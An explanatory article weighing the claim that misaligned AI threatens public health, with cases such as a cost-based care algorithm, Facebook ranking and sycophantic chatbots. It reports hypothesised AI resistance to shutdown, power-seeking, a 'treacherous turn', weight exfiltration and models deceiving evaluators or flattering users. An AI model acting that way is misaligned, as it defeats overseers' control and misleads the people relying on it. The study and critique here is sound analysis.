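# Misaligned AI as a public health threat: the argument, the evidence and the objections

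## What does it mean to call misaligned AI a public health threat?

Since 2023, several doctors and public health researchers have argued that misaligned artificial intelligence (AI) endangers the health of whole populations and, at the extreme, human survival. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues objectives that its developers or users did not intend. This argument had appeared in the medical press by June 2023, in the BMJ's *Misaligned AI constitutes a growing public health threat* (2023). Armitage (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health*, argued that AI as capable as human beings also threatens public health. The use of AI as a tool in hospitals and health departments is a separate subject.

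Calling misaligned AI a public health threat joins two fields that share little vocabulary. The claim can mean several things, some much easier to support than others.

### Misalignment, misuse and mistakes

A proxy objective is a measurable stand-in that a system optimises in place of what people want. For example, a video app company might want viewers to be glad they opened the app, but gladness is hard to measure, so its engineers use minutes watched as a proxy and train the recommendation system to maximise it. Training pushes the system towards whatever keeps people watching, which for some users is alarming clips after midnight. Nobody at the company wanted to keep people awake or tampered with the software, which does exactly what its training rewarded.

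The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of failure goal misspecification. It cites an experiment in which feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing those evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at producing correct answers. Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to affirm what its user believes or wants to hear, can arise in a similar way if users reward agreement. Misalignment can also occur when the objective is sound. In another experiment the report describes, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

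Misuse, unlike misalignment, involves a person deliberately using an AI system to do harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a hacker who gets an AI system's help in attacking critical infrastructure. The paper puts mistakes in a separate category, such as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. Its last category, structural risks, covers harms from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the damage.

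Shah and colleagues reserve "misalignment" for cases in which a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, though they count a learned bias as a form of knowing. The wider definition suits health better, because a viewer loses the same sleep whether or not anything inside the recommender represents the harm. But it also makes misalignment harder to distinguish from ordinary error, such as a program misreading one X-ray in fifty. That program has the right goal, so greater accuracy would fix the problem. Greater capability may make the video app worse, because its goal is wrong. Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence suggesting that more capable systems are more likely to exploit flaws in the feedback used to train them.

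Aligning an AI does not prevent people from misusing it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that an aligned artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks, would still carry a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. They also argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase this risk, although they think techniques without this side effect are possible in principle. Misalignment and misuse can also occur together. In an example from Shah and colleagues, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it copy its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) outside the developer's control.

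### How public health looks at a threat

Public health workers try to improve population health, which is the level and distribution of health in a whole population, rather than treat individual patients as clinicians do. They ask why people in one district fall ill more often than people in the next, and what would have kept them well. Distribution matters because average health can improve while the poorest people get sicker.

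Much of the work is prevention, and prevention needs an estimate of what a given danger costs. Epidemiologists speak of exposure, which means contact with a factor that may change health: tobacco smoke, lead, possibly a chatbot. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW) defines the burden due to a risk factor as the reduction in death and illness that would have followed if people had avoided the exposure. Hay, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*, make estimates of this sort for 204 countries and territories. (Readers who move between the two literatures should know that "AI exposure" in the glossary of Bengio and colleagues means something else, namely how far AI could affect a job.)

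Public health also covers the determinants of health, the social, economic and political conditions that shape how healthy people are. McCoy, Federspiel and colleagues (2023), in *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence*, argue that much of the danger from AI comes through its effects on these conditions, and Armitage counts unemployment from automation as a health problem for the same reason. An AI system can therefore damage health even if it is never used in health care. But almost any large social change affects health somehow, so the label "public health threat", used this broadly, gives a reader little idea of how serious the threat is.

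Seriousness is what the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, measures. The World Health Organization (WHO), in *Disease burden, 2000–2021* (2024), defines one DALY as the loss of the equivalent of one year of full health, and calculates it as a sum:

DALYs = years of life lost to early death (YLLs) + years lived with disability (YLDs)

For YLLs, statisticians multiply deaths by the years that people of that age could still have expected to live. For YLDs, they multiply the number of people living with a condition by a disability weight, which runs from 0 for perfect health to 1 for death. *Global, regional, and national burden of 12 mental disorders* (2022) draws its weights from surveys in nine countries and online, in which people read two descriptions of ill health and chose the healthier. Here is a small invented population with real values:

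- One man dies at 20: 1 × 62.6 = 62.6 YLLs.
- One hundred pupils live with anxiety for a year: 100 × 0.24 = 24 YLDs, which brings the total to 86.6 DALYs.

The 62.6 comes from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), in *What we measure and why* (2019). It is the remaining life expectancy of a 20-year-old man in Switzerland, which had the lowest male mortality at that age, and IHME uses the same figure for a death in Nigeria or Japan. The 0.24 comes from *Adolescent anxiety and depression*, a study of 53,894 Dutch secondary school pupils. With these values, the one death counts the same as about 260 pupils each spending a year with anxiety.

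Our World in Data's *Burden of disease* points out that the DALY has the advantage of putting causes that kill but disable few, such as drowning, on the same scale as causes that disable without killing, such as cataract. With AI, it could in principle compare a slight harm to a hundred million users with a handful of deaths. But the accounting has gaps that matter here. The Global Burden of Disease study, from which the mental disorder estimates come, assigns each death to a single underlying cause and classifies suicide as an injury. A suicide in which a chatbot played a part would therefore be counted as an injury, with no record of the chatbot. DALYs also count only losses to people who have been born, so the generations that an extinction would prevent add nothing to the total.

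### AGI, loss of control and extinction

The graver versions of the argument concern systems more capable than a video recommender. Bengio and colleagues still classed AGI as hypothetical in February 2026, and definitions of the term vary. Shah and colleagues, for instance, plan for AI that equals the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. Armitage predicts that an AGI will quickly become a superintelligence by improving its own code, but someone can accept both definitions and reject that prediction.

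Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues distinguish an active form, in which AI systems undermine human control, from a passive form, in which people gradually lose control by relying on AI for too many decisions. Misalignment makes loss of control more likely, but the two are different. The video app is misaligned, for example, but its engineers can still retrain it. Conversely, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption could by itself cause people to lose control, even if no AI system gains it.

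This literature often pairs "catastrophic" and "existential" as though they were interchangeable. A catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that kills or injures very large numbers of people. An existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Artificial intelligence challenges in the face of biological threats* summarises *The Precipice*, a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, who speaks of threats to humanity's long-term potential. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be a catastrophe, but the survivors could rebuild. A worldwide dictatorship that AI surveillance made permanent might count as existential even if it killed comparatively few people.

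The evidence for global catastrophe also differs from the evidence for extinction. *Extinction of the human species* lists three proposed routes from AI to global catastrophe: more destructive warfare, faster progress in other dangerous sciences, and loss of control of an AGI. It closely ties only the last to extinction. Evidence that AI could help start a terrible war therefore gives little reason to expect human extinction.

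### Four claims in one phrase

A person who calls misaligned AI a public health threat may be asserting any of the following.

1. **Present harm:** AI already damages population health.
2. **Mass death:** AI could kill people on a catastrophic scale, or all of them.
3. **Duty:** health professionals ought to act on the danger.
4. **Method:** the methods of public health suit the problem.

To establish present harm, epidemiologists must compare people exposed to an AI system with similar people who were not, and rule out other explanations for any difference in their health. For *misaligned* AI, they must also show that the harm came from an objective nobody intended. An article in Scientific American lists wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft and discrimination in health care among the harms AI already causes. Deepfake pornography is misuse, as are some of the other items on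 most such lists. Such cases are evidence that AI harms people, but very little evidence that misaligned AI does. McCoy and colleagues likewise attribute the three present-day threats they describe to "misused narrow AI" (narrow AI is built for a limited range of tasks).

The same article dismisses the "imagined potential to wipe out humanity". A person can consistently believe, as the article does, that AI causes harm now but won't cause mass death, or believe that today's chatbots do more good than harm and still fear their successors.

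Misaligned AI has not caused mass deaths that could be counted, so the argument has to set out what would need to be true for it to do so. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control: AI systems must have the capabilities to undermine human control, they must have a propensity to use those capabilities that way, and people must deploy them where they have the access and opportunity to do harm. If any one of these were missing, loss of control could not happen this way. Experts disagree about all of this. Some think extinction is plausible, while others think that the capabilities will never arrive or that monitoring will catch the danger in time. Health statistics from today's products cannot settle that dispute.

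Advocates of early action often appeal to the precautionary principle, the rule that serious possible harm justifies protective action before proof is complete. Shah and colleagues argue similarly that decisions about how to prevent severe harms can't wait until those harms have been observed in the world. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments risk making ineffective or unnecessary rules if they act early, but risk serious harm if they wait. The precautionary principle lowers the amount of proof needed for action, but it is not evidence that the harm is likely, and it doesn't settle which action to take or how much to spend on it.

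The claim that health professionals have a duty to act on AI risk is a moral one, so data alone can't establish it. BMJ Group (2023) announced the paper by McCoy and colleagues by saying that healthcare professionals have "a key role in raising awareness and sounding the alarm". Faerron Guzmán (2024), in *Global health in the age of AI*, writes that, given the existential risks, the global health community must contribute to how AI develops. Yet a large asteroid would kill more people than any disease, and hardly anyone thinks family doctors should watch for asteroids, because there is no reason to suppose they would be particularly useful. An argument for duty has to show why health professionals would be useful in dealing with AI. If it can, the duty might hold even at a low probability of disaster, provided that acting required little of them.

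Whether public health methods suit AI depends on the kind of harm. Surveillance requires cases that someone can recognise and report, and most epidemiological studies require groups with different degrees of exposure. Bengio and colleagues note that systematic data on how common and severe AI harms are remain limited for most risks. Better reporting could fix that for injuries that recur, but it could do much less about a loss of control that happens once and leaves nobody able to apply the lesson. AI might therefore be capable of causing mass death even if public health methods could not help prevent it, for example because only engineering remedies would work. Case reporting could also be useful for harms from chatbots even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence.

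## Who has made the argument, and how does it run?

Doctors and public health academics have made the case in a small number of mostly short articles published since May 2023. All are analysis, opinion or literature review. None of the authors carried out a new study, so the case is only as strong as its reasoning and sources.

### Calls for regulation and a treaty

McCoy and colleagues published the earliest of these articles in BMJ Global Health on 9 May 2023. Its lead authors were David McCoy, of the United Nations University in Kuala Lumpur, and Frederik Federspiel, of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine (Malay Mail, 2023). Two of their three co-authors, Ruth Mitchell and Carlos Umaña, held office in International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), a doctors' organisation that won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985.

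Only part of the article concerns misalignment. The authors begin with three threats from narrow AI: it helps governments and companies watch and manipulate people, it makes killing cheaper through weapons that pick their own targets, and it replaces workers. None of these threats requires software with an objective that nobody intended. A government that uses facial recognition to find dissidents has a system that does what the government wants, and an employer who automates a warehouse gets the savings he planned for. The evidence for these threats comes from politics and economics. *Doctors and public health experts join calls for halt to AI R&D*, BMJ Group's press release for the article, gives the authors' figures that at least 75 countries besides China have been expanding AI surveillance and that automation may eliminate tens to hundreds of millions of jobs over the coming decade.

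McCoy and colleagues raise misalignment in their discussion of AGI. They warn that people are trying to build machines far more intelligent and powerful than themselves, and that these machines could harm or subjugate humans "whether deliberately or not". According to Connected to India's *Artificial Intelligence is a serious threat to human existence*, the dangers they list include an AGI that attacks people, disrupts systems or uses up resources. They had no cases of such harm to count, because nobody had built an AGI, so they claim only that the potential for harm "is real and has to be considered", without estimating how likely it is.

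*Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence* asks governments to regulate AI, prohibit certain types and uses of it, and place a moratorium on the development of self-improving AGI. It also asks health professionals for evidence-based advocacy, on the precautionary principle. BMJ Group's press release overstated the proposal as a moratorium on AI research in general, whereas Becker's Hospital Review's *AI may pose 'existential threat,' physicians warn in BMJ* correctly limited it to self-improving AGI. The broader moratorium would stop work on software that reads mammograms, which the paper's proposal would allow to continue. But to enforce the narrower one, regulators would have to decide at what point a system that helps to write its successor's code counts as improving itself.

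About a month later, on 12 June 2023, the BMJ posted *Misaligned AI constitutes a growing public health threat*. The title focuses on misalignment, whereas McCoy and colleagues had focused mainly on misuse. It also makes a stronger claim than theirs about AGI, because a growing threat must already exist.

In January 2024 Faerron Guzmán, of the University of Maryland, treated the subject as a question of fairness between countries. He expects companies to bring AI's health benefits to rich countries first, and minorities and people in poor countries to suffer more from biased systems. Misaligned AI is the most drastic danger he names. He thinks it could disrupt supply chains, utilities and economic systems, and he also mentions nuclear weapons. His evidence of catastrophic risk is a poll and an open letter. He says a third of AI experts in the poll suggested that misuse of AI could cause a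 "nuclear-like catastrophe". The letter, published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, called for a pause in giant AI experiments. Both record experts' fears rather than observations of how a misaligned system behaves, and the poll, as he describes it, was about misuse.

Faerron Guzmán also treats AI that escapes human control and AI that is misaligned as the same thing. But an AI can be misaligned while humans still control it, like the video app, which its engineers could retrain. Anyone who equated the two might conclude that a system under firm control needs no further check on its objectives.

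He wants health professionals to take part at every stage, from the design of AI systems to the rules that hold their makers accountable. He also proposes a Global AI Treaty, and argues that health professionals have useful experience from the WHO's tobacco treaty. The proposed treaty would prohibit autonomous weapons, regulate mass surveillance, and set norms for transparency and fairness. Apart from a general requirement that AI be safe, these terms would address misuse and bias more than misalignment.

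### AGI and superintelligence

Armitage, a general practitioner with a post at the University of Nottingham, gives the fullest version of the argument about AGI in a journal article published in September 2025. He had made most of the same points to other GPs that May in *Artificial general intelligence* (Armitage, 2025), on the website BJGP Life.

Armitage divides the dangers of AGI into misuse and misalignment. Misuse includes cyberattacks on hospitals, false health information and help with weapons. He illustrates misalignment with hypothetical cases. An AGI with the goal of improving maternal health might sterilise women by force, because women who cannot become pregnant cannot die in childbirth. An AGI with the goal of controlling infectious disease might quarantine everybody. In both cases, a health minister would endorse the goal and the statistics would improve, but the AGI would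 override people's consent and liberty, which the statistics don't measure.

*Artificial superintelligence alignment in healthcare* (Ueda, Walston and colleagues, 2025) sets out the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's intelligence does not determine its aims. Believers in the danger use it to answer the objection that a machine as intelligent as a human being would know that no health ministry wants forced sterilisation. If the thesis is right, a system could understand exactly what the ministry meant and pursue the number anyway. The thesis does not establish how often developers' training methods would produce such a system, and Armitage's cases cannot establish it either, because he invented them to illustrate the danger.

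He then argues that an AGI would develop sub-goals that serve its main objective, such as gaining power or resisting shutdown. A system cannot reduce maternal deaths, or achieve any other objective, once people have switched it off, so it has a reason to stay on. In May Armitage wrote that a superintelligence "would almost certainly disable its own 'off switch'". The September article omits that sentence and mentions resisting shutdown only as one of the things an AGI might do. He goes on to list three ways humanity could then die out: deliberate extermination, starvation of resources, and collateral damage from whatever the AGI was doing.

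Armitage asks health professionals to form a coalition modelled on IPPNW, but he does not ask for a moratorium. The coalition would study how automation affects mental health, assess the biological threats that AGI might worsen, and explain the work of AI safety researchers to politicians and the public in terms of health effects.

Ueda and colleagues, 19 authors at Japanese universities and hospitals, many of them radiologists, consider how superintelligent systems could cause harm in hospitals. They imagine a system whose task is to minimise deaths in intensive care, and which succeeds by refusing to admit the sickest patients. Another, with the goal of 100% diagnostic accuracy, orders scans and invasive tests for everyone. They add to Armitage's argument by reviewing existing medical algorithms that learned the wrong thing, including pneumonia detectors that had partly learned to recognise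 which hospital an X-ray came from. They see these failures as mild examples of a problem that gets worse as systems become more capable.

Ueda and colleagues propose four layers of safeguards: technical methods, clinical practice, hospital governance and law. Clinicians would learn to recognise an AI system's limitations and might have to get a second opinion on critical AI diagnoses, and a hospital committee would have the power to pause a system. The paper compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. If each layer independently missed one failure in ten, only one in 10,000 would get past all four. But Ueda and colleagues also describe a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it is powerful enough to do otherwise. The layers would not then fail independently, because the same good behaviour would mislead the engineers, the doctors and the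 committee. The layers look much better suited to software that a hospital buys than to an AGI that a company runs elsewhere.

Magnavita (2026), an occupational health specialist in Rome, worries more about who will own superintelligence. His paper, *Superintelligence*, introduces a journal's special issue on new technologies in health care. He expects little benefit to public health if superintelligence has only military uses, and more inequality if a few people or states use it to maximise their revenue. He wants collective control, with taxes to pay for technologies that serve the public. He mentions that a superintelligence might pursue objectives that threaten human existence, and he cites both Armitage and Ueda and colleagues, but he thinks the ethical problems of new technologies mostly arise from misuse.

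These three articles are not independent support for the danger of misalignment. Magnavita cites the other two, and both of those rely on the same books, *Superintelligence* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and *Human Compatible* by the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

### One algorithm, three descriptions

One American algorithm illustrates how widely the authors differ. It selected patients for extra care, using the cost of their past treatment as a stand-in for medical need. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, the algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were.

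Ueda and colleagues call this misalignment because the developers gave the algorithm the wrong objective. Armitage lists the same algorithm among the harms of today's AI, as a case of algorithmic bias, and reserves the word "misaligned" for AGI. *AI-driven healthcare*, a 2026 paper on whether AI in medicine could become a public health burden, uses it to illustrate biased input data. The choice of label affects what evidence is available. If Ueda and colleagues are right, misaligned AI has already affected patients and researchers can study how, whereas the whole case rests on prediction if misalignment begins with AGI.

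Under the wider definition of misalignment used so far, Ueda and colleagues have the stronger argument, because the hospitals wanted to find the sickest patients but the algorithm looked for the most expensive ones. Correcting the data would not have been enough, since even perfectly accurate spending records measure spending rather than illness.

The authors also disagree about what would count as success. For Armitage, a superintelligence that reliably did what its makers wanted would remove one of his two kinds of danger. For Magnavita, it might make matters worse if its makers wanted to win wars or raise profits. McCoy and colleagues are closer to Magnavita, because their three threats from narrow AI would all remain even if the alignment problem were completely solved.

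### The argument step by step

None of these authors sets out the argument as a list of premises. The version below combines what their arguments have in common, and some of them might reject a step in it.

1. Anything that causes illness or death across a population, directly or by changing the conditions people live in, is a threat to public health.
2. AI developers will probably build AGI.
3. An AGI would probably improve itself until it became a superintelligence.
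4. Developers may fail to give such a system the objectives they intend.
5. A superintelligence with the wrong objectives could escape human control and kill people on a catastrophic scale, perhaps everyone.
6. Misaligned AI is therefore a threat to public health.
7. Health professionals ought to act against serious threats to public health where they can help, even before proof is complete.
8. They can help with this one.
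9. Health professionals therefore ought to act against misaligned AI.

The opening premise is close to a definition, and anyone who accepts that social conditions shape health will probably accept it. It is also the premise for which Armitage has health data, from three 1990s papers on unemployment and ill health. Of the 22 references in his May version, those three and an earlier article of his own are the only ones about health, and six come from AI companies or the head of one. The unemployment papers don't support the argument about misalignment, because an AGI that did exactly what employers asked of it would also put people out of work.

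Armitage relies on AI researchers to estimate when AGI will arrive. In a 2023 survey, their combined forecast was a 50% chance of AGI by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. He also quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. Altman has inside knowledge of his company's plans, but he also has a commercial interest in promoting its products. The survey is better evidence, but it records opinion, and a forecast that shifts by thirteen years between one annual survey and the next is not very stable.

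Armitage makes the threshold for AGI look sharper than it is. He classes all present systems as narrow AI, which cannot generalise beyond a specific task, but earlier in the same article he reports that language models have passed medical examinations in several languages, advised on antibiotics, triaged patients and written discharge summaries. If generality comes by degrees, AI might become dangerously misaligned before anyone agrees that AGI has arrived. The second premise would then be less necessary to the argument, and the danger would be more pressing.

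Armitage treats the self-improvement premise as likely, but Ueda and colleagues call it hypothetical and trace it to a 1966 paper that the mathematician I. J. Good presented as speculation. Armitage cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2047. The same researchers gave a 50% chance of full automation of labour only by 2116. If an AGI quickly became a superintelligence, it is hard to see why machines would need another 69 years to take over the remaining jobs. Slow adoption and the wording of the survey questions might explain part of the gap, but the forecast does not support a rapid explosion of intelligence.

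The premise that developers may fail to set the right objective has the best support, because it has already happened with simpler systems. The American care algorithm is an example, but it also shows that such faults can be corrected. Researchers found the fault, and the racial bias fell dramatically when they replaced cost with direct measures of illness. Ueda and colleagues explain that the fault was easy to expose because the algorithm's inputs were clear and its logic was fairly simple. They expect a superintelligence to be much harder to inspect. That seems plausible, but the evidence from hospitals shows only that objectives go wrong, so the claim that people would be unable to correct them is an extrapolation.

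The health papers take their reasoning about catastrophe from AI researchers and philosophers. *Extinction of the human species* describes a typical version, in which a highly capable system treats human oversight as an obstacle and then alters the Earth's environment on a large scale, indifferent to whether humans survive. Medical training gives no special insight into whether a machine would do this. Doctors can reasonably rely on other experts, as those who campaigned against nuclear weapons relied on physicists, but the physics of the bomb was settled, while AI researchers still disagree about loss of control. A doctor's agreement therefore gives readers who doubt the AI researchers no further reason to accept their conclusion.

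The argument also needs all four uncertain premises to be true. If AGI has a 70% chance of arriving, and each later step has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. At 10% per step, it is one in 10,000. Armitage gives a figure for only one of the four steps, the arrival of AGI. Multiplying the chances like this may understate the danger because it leaves out routes that skip a step, such as an AGI that does enormous damage without becoming a superintelligence.

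### From a threat to a duty

Even if misaligned AI threatens public health, it doesn't follow that doctors have a duty to act. McCoy and colleagues use the precautionary principle to argue that they do. A more general case for a duty appears in *Existential Health Care Ethics*, a 2025 issue of the AMA Journal of Ethics on human extinction. It has articles on nuclear war, infectious disease and the environment, but none with AI in the title. In his editorial, Devin Kellis asks whether clinicians have special obligations to ensure humanity's survival, and whether these would conflict with traditional medical ethics. He argues that health professionals can use their moral, social and cultural authority to help society deal with global threats.

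Kellis and the philosopher Émile Torres also use a thought experiment to show how much of the argument depends on extinction. World A has 11 billion people and World B has 10 billion. A catastrophe kills 10 billion people in each, leaving a billion survivors in World A and none in World B. People who hold a "further-loss" view think the second catastrophe is worse because it also destroys something beyond the lives of those who die, such as humanity's future, while people who hold an "equivalence" view see no such extra loss. Both can agree that doctors have a reason to prevent 10 billion deaths, so the duty doesn't require longtermism, the philosophy that gives great weight to humanity's distant future. Kellis in fact wants health care to be wary of the harm that some longtermists' projects do.

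The claim that health professionals can help has the least support. Armitage says they have the public's trust, experience of explaining risks, and international networks, but he cites no sources in that section, compared with around fifty in the rest of his article. He and Faerron Guzmán argue mainly from precedent, Armitage from the campaign against nuclear war and Faerron Guzmán from tobacco and climate change. These precedents show that doctors have organised around large threats before. Whether doctors would have the same influence over AI companies depends on how similar the problems are, which neither author examines in detail.

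The conclusion that health professionals ought to act also leaves open what they should ask for. McCoy and colleagues want a moratorium, but the case for one needs two further premises: that it would reduce the danger, and that this reduction would justify delaying AGI. The first depends on whether rival countries would comply, and McCoy and colleagues themselves warn of a mutually destructive arms race. The second depends on what AGI would do for health if it went well. Armitage thinks it could revolutionise health care, and Ueda and colleagues hope that an aligned superintelligence might cure diseases that doctors cannot treat today. If they are right, a delay would also lead to deaths that AGI could have prevented.

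## Have misaligned systems already harmed people's health?

Misaligned AI systems have very probably harmed people's health already, but researchers have measured the faults in these systems much better than the resulting illness. The main cases are a hospital algorithm, the ranking of posts on Facebook, and chatbots that agree with their users too readily.

### Health spending as a proxy for medical need

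The American algorithm that used cost as a stand-in for illness is the best documented case because the researchers who exposed it had access to details that companies usually keep secret. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had the algorithm's inputs, objective and scores, as well as the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

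The hospital wanted to find patients for a care management programme, in which dedicated nurses and extra appointments help people with complex illnesses. The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict the cost of their care the following year. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling patients who scored between the 55th and 97th percentiles.

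The cost predictions were accurate. At the median score, care went on to cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, mistrust and doctors' treatment of Black patients all contribute to this gap. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

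The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure is widely quoted, but calculating it required knowing each patient's actual health, which a hospital would not know in advance. When the researchers trained replacement algorithms on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group if the algorithm predicted total cost, and 26.7% if it predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up.

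Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, but their oversight did little to correct for a bad objective. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have made the share 18.3%, while picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised it to 26.9%. Doctors probably corrected so little because none of them could see the pattern from one patient's file.

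All these figures concern places in a programme. Obermeyer and colleagues did not follow the patients who missed out, so their study cannot show how many had a heart attack or lost a kidney as a result. Health systems generally consider the programmes effective, so some avoidable illness is likely, but there is no count of deaths or DALYs. The number of people affected is also uncertain. Armitage writes that the algorithm affected over 200 million people in the United States, but in the original paper that figure is an industry estimate for all tools of this kind.

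After the researchers contacted Optum, the algorithm's developer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers suggested keeping the same inputs and training process but having the algorithm predict a combination of health and cost instead of cost alone. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Optum thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading". New York's health and financial regulators wrote to the head of UnitedHealth Group about the algorithm, as Fierce Healthcare reported in *New York Insurance Regulator to Probe Optum Algorithm for Racial Bias* (2019).

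Not everyone adopted the remedy. In written evidence to the US Senate, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) said that many of the biased algorithms he and his colleagues had studied were still in use. He wanted public insurers to require developers to be honest about what their products predict, so that nobody could sell a forecast of costs as a forecast of "health needs".

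The US government took a different approach that May, when it banned discrimination through "patient care decision support tools" in a rule published in the Federal Register (2024). The law firm Manatt explains in *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* that the rule combines a general ban with a duty to make reasonable efforts to identify risky tools. That duty covers only tools that use race or another protected characteristic as an input. The cost algorithm did not use race, so a hospital could fulfil the duty without examining it, although the general ban would still apply. In June 2026 the US health department, HHS (2026), announced that a court had struck down part of the rule in a case about gender identity, and that the rule's core protections remained in effect.

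### Engagement and vaccine misinformation

Facebook typically ranked posts by engagement, meaning their total reactions, comments and shares. Health agencies, and presumably most users, wanted reliable information about COVID-19 vaccines. The ranking damaged health only if it showed people more misleading content than they would otherwise have seen and that content put some of them off vaccination. The best evidence on exposure comes from inside Facebook, and the best evidence on persuasion comes from academics.

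*As anti-vaccine comments began proliferating, Facebook froze* (Los Angeles Times, 2021) describes an internal Facebook test, using documents from the whistleblower Frances Haugen. Facebook's researchers ranked vaccine posts by trustworthiness instead of engagement for more than 6,000 users in the United States, Mexico, Brazil and the Philippines. The change reduced the content users saw that fact-checkers had debunked by nearly 12%, and increased content from bodies such as the WHO by 8%. The reported results don't include whether anyone got vaccinated.

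They also don't show that engagement ranking is worse than every alternative. In an experiment during the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. These users saw more content from untrustworthy sources than users who kept the normal feed. The experiment concerned politics rather than vaccines, but it suggests that a company can't remove misinformation simply by switching off the algorithm and needs a better way to rank posts.

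The most ambitious estimate of persuasion comes from Allen, Watts and Rand's *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (2024). They measured in experiments how vaccine headlines changed people's intention to get vaccinated, then predicted the effect of 13,206 links that circulated on Facebook in the first three months of 2021, weighting each by how many people had seen it. According to CIDRAP's news summary, *Study*, links that fact-checkers had flagged as false lowered the intention to vaccinate by 0.05 percentage points per US user. Vaccine-sceptical links that nobody had flagged lowered it by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

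Flagged links did more damage per view, but they got only 8.7 million views, or 0.3% of all views of vaccine links. By contrast, more than 50 million people saw a single Chicago Tribune story about a doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination. The headline was true, but it encouraged readers to infer that the vaccine had killed him, which nobody had established. In an exploratory analysis, Allen, Watts and Rand estimated that as many as 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the unflagged sceptical content.

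This estimates the effect of the content, and the ranking was responsible for only part of it. Combining the two pieces of evidence gives a rough estimate of that part. If the trust-based ranking had cut the effect of flagged falsehoods by 12%, it would have raised intentions by 0.12 × 0.05 = 0.006 percentage points, or about 14,000 of Facebook's 233 million US users. The gain could have been much larger if the new ranking had also reduced the unflagged content, but a ranking that favours trustworthy sources might well have kept the Chicago Tribune near the top.

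Other experiments suggest that the effect may be small. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes that misinformation has a small average effect on intentions. In one trial, five social media posts containing misinformation slightly reduced the number of people in Britain and the United States who said they would "definitely" get vaccinated. In another experiment, *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, people who read anti-vaccine headlines were no less willing to get vaccinated than the control group. A small average effect can still cause deaths when hundreds of millions of people see the content, but modest errors in the experiments could greatly change the estimated total.

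This case is also difficult to call misalignment because the harm was partly the result of a business decision. Facebook didn't intend its ranking to discourage vaccination. But the researchers reported their results in March 2021, when only 10% of Americans had received a first dose, and Facebook waited until April to adopt many of the suggested changes and shelved others. Employees also proposed turning off comments on vaccine posts, after finding that up to 60% of those comments were hostile to vaccines or reluctant about them, but the company did not do so. Facebook said that it had needed time to consider and implement the changes. During that month, it knew what the ranking was doing and had the means to change it.

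### Chatbots and mental health

Sycophancy comes from training a chatbot to give answers people like. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a second model to predict those preferences, and then train the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. People's approval is a proxy for usefulness and honesty, and it is a poor one when the honest answer is unwelcome. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that both human evaluators and the models that predict their preferences sometimes favoured a well-written answer that agreed with the user over a correct one.

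On 25 April 2025, OpenAI made the problem worse with an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The update made the chatbot excessively flattering, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. One user posted an exchange in which the chatbot praised a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Its standard tests had looked good, and users in a trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

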